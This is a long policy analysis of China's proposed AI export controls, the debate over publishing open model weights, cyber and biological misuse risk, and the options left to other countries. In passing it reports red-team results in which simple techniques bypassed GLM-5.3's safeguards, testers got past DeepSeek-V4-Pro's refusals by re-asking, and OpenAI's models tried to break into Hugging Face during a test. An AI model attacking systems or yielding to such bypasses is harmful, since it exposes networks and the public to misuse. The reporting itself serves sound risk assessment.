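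On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. English-language headlines, such as AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), called this approval, which makes the step sound more like a licence than it was. The announcement requires companies to register and doesn't describe a decision to approve or refuse. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models.

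MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The founder of a start-up told 财联社 that companies used to have to guess what was allowed, which often made them cautious abroad. Two large companies completed registration in under a week, which is encouraging for the others. But they did so while the government was trying to reassure foreign users, and their registrations don't show how officials would treat a model that worried them.

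### Testing Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Both of these models would meet one of the tests, though not the same one.

| | Proposed limit | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, FLOP | 10^26 | perhaps 1.7 × 10^25 | about 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Parameters | 2 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| World ranking | top 10 | not needed, as size is enough | in the top 10, according to 南风窗 |
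| Weights already public | exempt if so | yes | yes |

The compute figure for Kimi K3 is a rough guess that assumes the model activates 3% of its parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even if the true figure is several times higher, it would still be under 10^26.

The compute test would cover few Chinese models in the near term, because mixture-of-experts designs need little arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the limit, ten times the amount it was trained on. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used all of them for every token would reach the limit after only 8.3 trillion tokens.

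Unlike fixed numbers, the ranking test keeps up with progress. But its result depends on who does the ranking. CAISI, for example, placed V4-Pro about six months further behind than DeepSeek's own tests did. A developer also can't be sure of a new model's rank before releasing it, and a model could leave the top ten a few months later without having changed.

Neither model's weights would need a licence, because both sets are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 南风窗, but Baidu has not released its weights. Baidu could still sell access through an API, but it would need a licence to install the model on a foreign bank's servers.

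The exemption covers only what a developer has published. The proposed list includes training methods, 财联社 reports, and most developers keep some of their methods private. DeepSeek might therefore need a licence to teach a foreign partner how it trained V4-Pro, even though the partner can download the model for free.

### Barring users or controlling transfers

The June order cut off online access to the model because Washington was worried about what someone could do with it. The Chinese proposal would leave online access alone, since Beijing is mainly trying to keep technology and companies out of foreign hands. A foreign criminal could use a restricted Chinese model through its API without breaking the export rules, and a foreign laboratory could distil it the same way. The developer's own safeguards would have to stop them.

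The Chinese approach is easier to apply. A company knows from the contract when it is installing a model for a foreign customer, and it knows when a foreign company has bought the company itself. It doesn't have to find out the nationality of every user. The listed triggers also don't cover a foreign engineer working for a Chinese company inside China, whereas the June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco.

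China's own researchers face more risk, because breaking technology export rules can lead to an exit ban and adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue creates more ways to break them.

The published thresholds give Chinese companies more warning than Anthropic had. The companies also had a chance to influence the rules. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adjusted the AI entries over several months to reflect companies' concerns. But the ministry can extend the registration duty to more cases by issuing a notice, so the thresholds limit its power less firmly than they appear to.

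### A licence for a file anyone can copy

An export licence normally names a buyer and a use, and the government can punish the seller or refuse the next shipment if the buyer breaks the conditions. That can work for a closed model on one customer's servers, though the customer might still leak the weights. It can't work for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3 takes just over three hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

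Publishing a model only in China wouldn't solve the problem either. Chinese websites would have to check each downloader's nationality, much as Anthropic would have had to, and a single Chinese user could still upload the file elsewhere. Moonshot can't withdraw Kimi K3 the way Anthropic could switch off Fable when the order came.

A government can therefore control open weights only before their first release. An automatic licence gives officials notice of a release and perhaps time to ask the developer to delay it, but does little more unless they are willing to withhold the licence. Oddly, under the proposal a company would need an ordinary licence to sell a restricted model to one foreign customer, but could get an automatic one to openly release it to everybody, including that customer.

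This approach makes sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies from buying exclusive control of Chinese technology while keeping Chinese models popular abroad. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, similarly said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalogue helps prevent advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked". The approach makes much less sense as a way to stop dangerous technology from spreading out of control, the ministry's other stated aim. A model that can help attack computer networks is more dangerous when everyone has it than when one company does. The ban on technology for generating malicious code addresses part of that risk, but a general-purpose model can have the same ability without being built for it.

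## The argument over open sharing and controlled access

A government can control open weights only before their first release, so whether developers should publish powerful models at all is an important question. It split the American technology industry in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and news spread that US officials might ban Chinese open models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on its website. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

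### The case for open sharing

The letter's main economic argument is that open models increase competition. A business that can download a good model doesn't have to pay frontier prices for every task, and many companies can compete to host and adapt it. The signatories say this keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". In an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Users can change how an open model behaves, whereas the developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for everyone.

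Even if open models increase competition among models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, think they are unlikely to reduce concentration among suppliers of computing power and specialised hardware. Nvidia sells chips to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed, rent out such chips. All three companies would gain if models became cheap and plentiful.

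The letter also argues that outsiders can make open models safer by studying them, whereas closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns about the misuse of open models, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that an AISI team needs access to weights for its safety research.

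The signatories compare this with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison is weaker for misuse, because a web server's owner wants a security flaw fixed and installs the repair, while a criminal using an AI model prefers the version without the new safeguard and can keep using it indefinitely.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on a supplier. AISI describes them as a base "that providers can't change or deprecate". The June order that cut off Fable 5 gave foreign companies a practical reason to want this. But they would still depend on a developer for the next model, and could fall behind within months if that developer stopped publishing weights.

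The Chinese government emphasises the benefit of open sharing to poorer countries. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Xi also wanted to prevent "new historical injustice in AI", Scientific American reports. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks China's offer may appeal to countries that can't afford frontier American models, and sees an opportunity for China "to cultivate global dependency" on its technology. A country with no chips would still have to pay someone to run a free model.

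Beijing's support for openness has limits. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently found the risk acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change that judgment, because China already watches its internet closely, but thinks a threat of cyber attacks on Chinese interests might.

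### The case for controlled access

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic objects to publishing the dangerous ones. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair safeguards and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses all of these options once the weights are public.

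A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they can retrain the model for harmful uses or remove the code that prevents such uses. Attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Researchers have looked for safeguards that survive changes to the model, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that current ones typically fail.

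Defenders of open models can reply that most users neither know how to remove safeguards nor want to, and that closed developers' controls can be evaded too. If Anthropic's accusations about distillation are right, Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fake accounts to access its models. But Anthropic could at least detect those accounts and close them.

Publishing an American model also helps Chinese rivals, as Meta's Llama helped DeepSeek. Security officials worry about China's open models too. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to US national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems.

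OpenAI has argued both sides. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which Ball called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI signed Huang's letter soon afterwards, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August Brockman warned about open models with cyber skills at or near the frontier.

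The US government is divided too. In 2025 the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for a breach, according to Axios. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese laboratories. Neither idea went ahead, but some of the officials who opposed such measures, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026. David Sacks continued to defend open models from outside government. An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. The source didn't name the laboratories, so the claim doesn't confirm or refute Amodei's denial.

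### What an open model adds

Kapoor and colleagues proposed making this argument more precise by asking about *marginal risk*, the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. An open model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if an encyclopaedia has the same description.

Kapoor and colleagues' test has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, and describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk open models add, estimates how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the assumptions. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six couldn't show how much risk open models added, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

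Marginal risk can differ greatly between threats. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from using open models to discover software flaws, because attackers and defenders already had automated tools. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models were already causing that harm and developers of closed models could enforce rules against it.

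How much an open model adds also depends on what it is compared with. If a closed model of equal ability is on general sale, an open one adds mainly privacy, lower prices and freedom from safeguards. The open model adds much more if the closed one is available only to selected defenders. Comparing each open model only with the last one can hide a growing risk. If twelve releases each increased a risk by 10%, none would look alarming, but together they would more than triple it.

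Kapoor and colleagues say their framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish a model, because it doesn't include a way to weigh the risk against the benefits. It also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Cyber attacks

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Open models have since become much better at finding these flaws, especially Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. Z.ai trained it specifically to find them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

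Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The security company Irregular also tested it (reported in AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The table gives their findings and those of the British and American government institutes.

| Open model | Source | Finding |
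|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | About level with the best closed models of 4–7 months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts; the best closed models managed 6 or 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, in Axios | Beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but trailed both at exploiting them |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, in AsiaOne | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model |
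| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Can build complete attacks on its own; simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64–100% of the time |

The best closed models are still better at carrying out attacks, so the marginal risk from open models depends more on their weaker safeguards than on their capabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in that result, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and AISI got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again.

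Open models can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. But extra attempts may not make up for lower skill, because DeepSeek's model got less far than an older and weaker Claude model.

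These tests show what the models can do in a laboratory, and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. Skilled people can also do much of the work without such models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos models were finding. The added risk is probably greatest from less skilled attackers, and from criminal groups that want to attack many more targets with the same staff. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that a private AI agent could help criminals at every stage of an attack, from breaking in to spreading through the victim's network.

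Saxe's examples of such attacks come from Anthropic's reports, which Anthropic could write because it can see how customers use its models. A criminal running GLM-5.3 on rented chips would leave no such record with Z.ai, so a lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that they are rare.

Open models can help defenders too. In July 2026 OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face during a test, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself. The attacking models were closed and under their developer's control. The incident supports the letter's claim that defenders need strong models they can run themselves, though one incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models overall.

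### Biological weapons

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cyber attack (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The resulting model was still less capable in these areas than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the level the company classed as high risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology.

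That was reassuring about gpt-oss, but open models have improved a great deal since. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as an OpenAI model released much later than o3, and CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

The best reply is that knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* says the hard limits include practical skill, laboratories, materials and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. It adds that closed models can give much of the same written help. Two 2024 studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over the internet in getting information.

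AI may now be weakening one of those limits. In its report on AI trends, AISI says models outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, which is part of practical skill. A model still can't provide the virus samples or equipment, or get a suspicious DNA order past a supplier's checks.

The evidence of added risk is therefore weaker in biology than in cyber security, but the possible harm is much greater. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days. People who agree about the evidence may still disagree about how much of it a government needs before restricting a model.

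### The time defenders have to prepare

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model of similar ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale. It gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

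Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, 20 weeks after that announcement. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks by itself. This suggests that the head start in this skill was under five months, though it doesn't prove that the two models are equally good.

After a software maker finds a flaw, it has to write a repair and every user has to install it. Suppose a hospital takes three months to install repairs. If open models are ten months behind closed ones, software makers have seven months to find the flaw and fix it. A four-month lag leaves them one month. If the lag is under three months, attackers will get the open model before the hospital has installed the repair, however quickly the software maker works.

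The lag that AISI measures has already shrunk to 4–7 months, though even that is a large difference in ability. In early 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model 4–7 months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long. But an attacker can break into a badly maintained network without the best model.

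Kapoor and colleagues judged the added cyber risk to be low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better tools. That becomes less true as the gap shrinks. With no gap, attackers and defenders would have the same tools. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all, but a software maker can see its own code and send one repair to millions of users.

Chip controls and safeguards against distillation could give defenders more time to prepare by slowing Chinese developers. The extra months would be of little use if American laboratories kept their strongest models to themselves, because defenders can start preparing only when they get access.

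### Staged and vetted access

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models best at attacking software. This lets defenders use the models while the developer monitors that use. The drawback is that somebody has to choose which defenders get access. Z.ai argues that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. A government may also limit access by nationality, as the US government did with Mythos 5 in June.

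Small teams benefit when a Glasswing partner repairs widely used software. But the repair doesn't help with programs the teams wrote themselves or networks they set up badly.

Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, letting selected security partners test the model before it published the weights about two weeks later, three days ahead of its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Such a delay is long enough to find serious problems with the model but far too short to fix the world's software, so it works as a safety measure only if the developer is willing to cancel the release.

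Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. These systems work only when the company serving the model runs them. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only its trained refusals, which Fasano and colleagues could often bypass.

### Tests before release, and smaller models

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, from any country. Sacks mocked this as a "DMV for AI", referring to the American state offices that license drivers. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries do well despite safety regulation.

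Testers of an open model also have to consider how other people might modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that ordinary tests show only the minimum danger, so developers should also retrain a copy for harmful purposes and test that. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and still released the model. But a determined attacker may later find a better way to retrain a released model, and the developer can't withdraw it.

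Testing would also have to be international, because a model that failed an American test could still be released in China. Amodei thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons risks, since they threaten China too. Schaefer expects China to require more testing before release in any case, but its tests and passing standards might differ from American ones.

Some companies, including OpenAI and Google, publish only smaller models. This gives researchers and businesses something useful while limiting the risk, but size is a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, yet CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 160 gigabytes. Four rented H100s could hold them for $6 to $12 an hour, so hardware costs won't stop many criminals.

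A developer can instead try to leave out the dangerous skill, as Moonshot said it did with the upgraded model it launched in October. Leaving out the ability to carry out browser attacks is easier than leaving out general programming ability, which defenders and attackers both use. Someone with the weights can also train the missing skill back in.

### Where the two sides really differ

The two sides agree on more of the facts than their slogans suggest. The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control after release. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and give customers more control. They disagree about who gains more when everyone has a powerful model. The letter predicts that wide access will help defenders, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers. The evidence so far doesn't settle this for cyber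 security, and waiting for evidence in biology may be too dangerous.

The two sides also disagree about whether control can last. The Wilson Center argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever Washington does to American developers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Temporary restrictions can still be useful, because a six-month delay could give defenders time to repair thousands of flaws. But a delay requires every developer near the frontier to cooperate, including Chinese developers, and each has a commercial reason to publish first.

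Even people who worry about powerful AI disagree about who should control it. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the models inside the leading laboratories are more dangerous than open ones, which are less capable. The writer works for a company that serves open models, but the attempted break-in at Hugging Face gives the argument some support. Keeping a model closed doesn't protect the public from its developer's mistakes. Government control causes other problems, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

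Concerns about safety and national advantage lead to different policies. Someone concerned only about misuse should object to an American open model as much as to an equally capable Chinese one, while someone concerned about American influence should want the United States to publish more. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) tries to serve both aims by calling for a national effort to build safer American open models. These could draw businesses away from Chinese models, but criminals could still use whichever model had the weakest safeguards.

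A ban on American companies using Chinese models would do even less for safety. As Amodei points out, people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers and protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competition, but criminals could still download GLM-5.3 as easily as before. Amodei most fears an authoritarian government having the world's most powerful AI. Such a government could keep its model secret, so he puts more weight on restricting chips than on restricting open weights.

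## What the restrictions leave to other countries

No company outside the United States and China is among the leaders in frontier AI. People in nearly 150 countries use the technology, but the two countries control most of its infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). The rest of the world depends on chips that the US government licenses for export, models that American companies can switch off, and model weights that Chinese companies choose to publish.

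### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that countries other than the United States and China have acquired about 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022. The American share was 72% over the whole period and is growing. Yam News, a Taiwanese site, reports from the same data that it reached 78% in the first half of 2026. The estimates rely on customs records, which work well here because Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips.

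If the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 18% of them would be 3.6 million, about twice what OpenAI was using. That would be enough for more than a hundred simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the chips are spread across many countries and owners, and some of the owners are American. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and they run data centres on several continents.

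Very little of the computing power outside the United States and China goes into training large models. The writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the two countries account for nearly all of it. The table shows this alongside researcher counts from the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
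| NeurIPS authors, by workplace, 2025 | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Estimated frontier training compute | nearly all, with China | nearly all, with the US | close to none |

Other countries have a quarter of the researchers, but many of those researchers work for American companies. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but neither has a frontier developer.

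### How close anyone else has come

France's Mistral is the best-known independent developer outside the United States and China. In May 2025, its Medium 3 model was about 12 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index, a gap of about ten months at the frontier's recent rate of progress. That measurement is a year and a half old, and Mistral has since released stronger models. In December 2025, it said it had trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 H200 chips. Completing a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days would take about 11 times as many.

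South Korea has made a more deliberate attempt, with a government contest to build a national model. LG's entry, K-EXAONE, has 236 billion parameters and was released around the start of 2026. In LG's own tests it did slightly better than Alibaba's Qwen3 of July 2025, which would put it about nine index points, or eight months, behind the best American model of the time. Developers' own tests tend to overstate their models' performance, as DeepSeek's did, so the real gap was probably larger. Still, LG was closer to the leading Chinese developers than its low profile suggests.

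Developers in Japan and India have mostly built smaller models for their own languages. In February 2026, the Indian start-up Sarvam, which uses government-subsidised chips, announced one with 105 billion parameters, about a twenty-seventh the size of Kimi K3. The United Arab Emirates has more money and electricity to spare than most countries, but it needs the US government's permission to buy the chips.

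### Licensed chips in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The finished campus could hold about 4.5 million H100 equivalents if each used 1.1 kilowatts, as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025. That is more than all the countries outside the United States and China had combined at that time.

The Emirati government accepted conditions: it promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent chips from being diverted, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would allow imports of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, but that only a fifth would go to G42, the Emirati AI company behind the campus, and the rest to American companies. G42 had removed Huawei's equipment from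 its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That many chips would have very roughly the computing power of 88,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about twice as many chips to finish in 100 days. So G42 could legally train a large model, though not one at the frontier of late 2026.

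Washington can also change the terms for reasons that have little to do with chip security. According to a July 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the United States relaxed its chip curbs for the Emirates after their support in the conflict with Iran. A country that gets chips as a reward for support might lose its supply after a disagreement. The war is another risk. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

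### Europe after the June order

European customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic complied with the American order. The Next Web pointed out that the US government, not Anthropic, controlled when companies that had built products on the models would regain access.

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the European Commission signed a declaration of closer cooperation with the United States under Pax Silica, an American initiative on the supply chains behind AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU committed to working with partners on "AI and supply chain security". The Commission had probably been preparing to sign since before the order, so the signature isn't a response to the shutdown. But the shutdown didn't stop the EU from moving closer to the country responsible for it.

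Some Europeans want more computing power of their own as protection against being cut off. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a project that imagines the continent's future with AI, argues that foreign governments will "think twice" about cutting off a region that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. European data centres would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic controlled the weights and had to obey the order wherever the chips were. They could have run an open-weight model instead. Eighteen H100s can hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3, so a large bank could prepare this fallback on its own, but serving a whole economy would take far more chips.

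Europe's strongest bargaining position is in chipmaking rather than data centres, because the most advanced chips require ASML's lithography machines. A threat to withhold the machines would also hurt ASML and the European companies that buy those chips, and governments would have to agree on it. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe weakens its own bargaining power by having no cohesive semiconductor policy.

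Other countries also have positions in the supply chain that they may not be using. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the chain into 137 elements and compared the positions 47 countries have with those their policies mention. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions, only one of which involves production on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Government policies tend to cover finished language models and investment but leave out materials, packaging and networking equipment. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a local headquarters nor a local factory proves that the government controls the activity.

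### A Singaporean model on Chinese weights

AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3, a model with 32 billion parameters, which it trained further on about 100 billion tokens of text in the region's languages. Alibaba had trained the original on 36 trillion tokens. The rule for training compute gives:

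Alibaba: 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

AI Singapore: 6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP

AI Singapore therefore did about 1/360 of the arithmetic. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 64 H100s could do that much in ten days. A small country can get a useful national model this way for the cost of a modest research project, but it doesn't learn how to train the original model.

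Singapore's dependence on Alibaba is fairly mild, because it already has the weights, and other versions of SEA-LION use models from Meta and Google. The dependence would matter more if American companies stopped publishing good open models, or if Alibaba kept more of its best models behind an API, as it did with Qwen 3 Max.

The same method appeals to countries close to the United States. In September 2025, researchers in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an earlier model from China's Qwen series. At the time, the Emirates were also negotiating for American chips.

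Some other governments want to avoid Chinese models. In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry dropped the internet company Naver from its contest because part of Naver's entry used weights from the Chinese model Qwen. Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina that Taiwan is developing a model from government data and local languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese models and training data.

### What Pax Silica offers

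The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Kertai (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026 in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*. The AI Opportunity Statement, a 2026 document, had 35 signatories. It commits them to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

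Pax Silica's founding declaration covers minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, according to the text quoted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. They also agree on the importance of coordinating enforcement to keep sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". Partners are thus expected to help with the controls, but they are not guaranteed access.

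Singapore's experience shows how little that promise guarantees. It was a founding signatory and also signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology, along with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the Emirates and Britain. Combs (2026) reported this in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* on 16 November 2026, the same day BIS released the rule requiring exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore.

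The San Francisco Declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The plans also include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how these will be financed. Epoch AI notes that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. At that rate, the fund equals a little over two hours of spending.

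Critics say Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports these criticisms but defends the initiative. Pax Silica may help members most by bringing investment in mines, factories and data centres. That could improve a country's place in the supply chain, but it wouldn't give the country a frontier developer.

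### What the World AI Cooperation Organization offers

China's alternative is a treaty organisation based in Shanghai. Li Qiang proposed it in his 2025 speech, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement with China on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 6 November, China became the first of the 38 founding members to ratify the agreement, and the organisation was still preparing to operate (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

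According to the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement defines the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and governance for the benefit of humanity. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organization's objectives. Neither account mentions supplying chips, and China would struggle to provide many while Huawei can't meet demand at home.

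The Chinese government has made more specific offers than the organisation has. Ng and Chan report that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, and 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. If all the training places went to the organisation's 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a ministry or a university use AI better, but a frontier laboratory needs a few hundred people with experience of large training runs.

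A vice-minister also promised to "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). This is China's most valuable offer, but countries can accept it without joining a treaty organisation. Companies can use the models too, as Airbnb does with Qwen.

The emphasis on training matches what governments ask for. Brookings reports that in consultations before a UN meeting on AI, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Writing in DigiChina before the eight later signatures, Kendra Schaefer thought China's offer was more attractive than its earlier attempts at technology governance, most of which achieved little, but she wanted to see a broader range of countries join before calling it a success.

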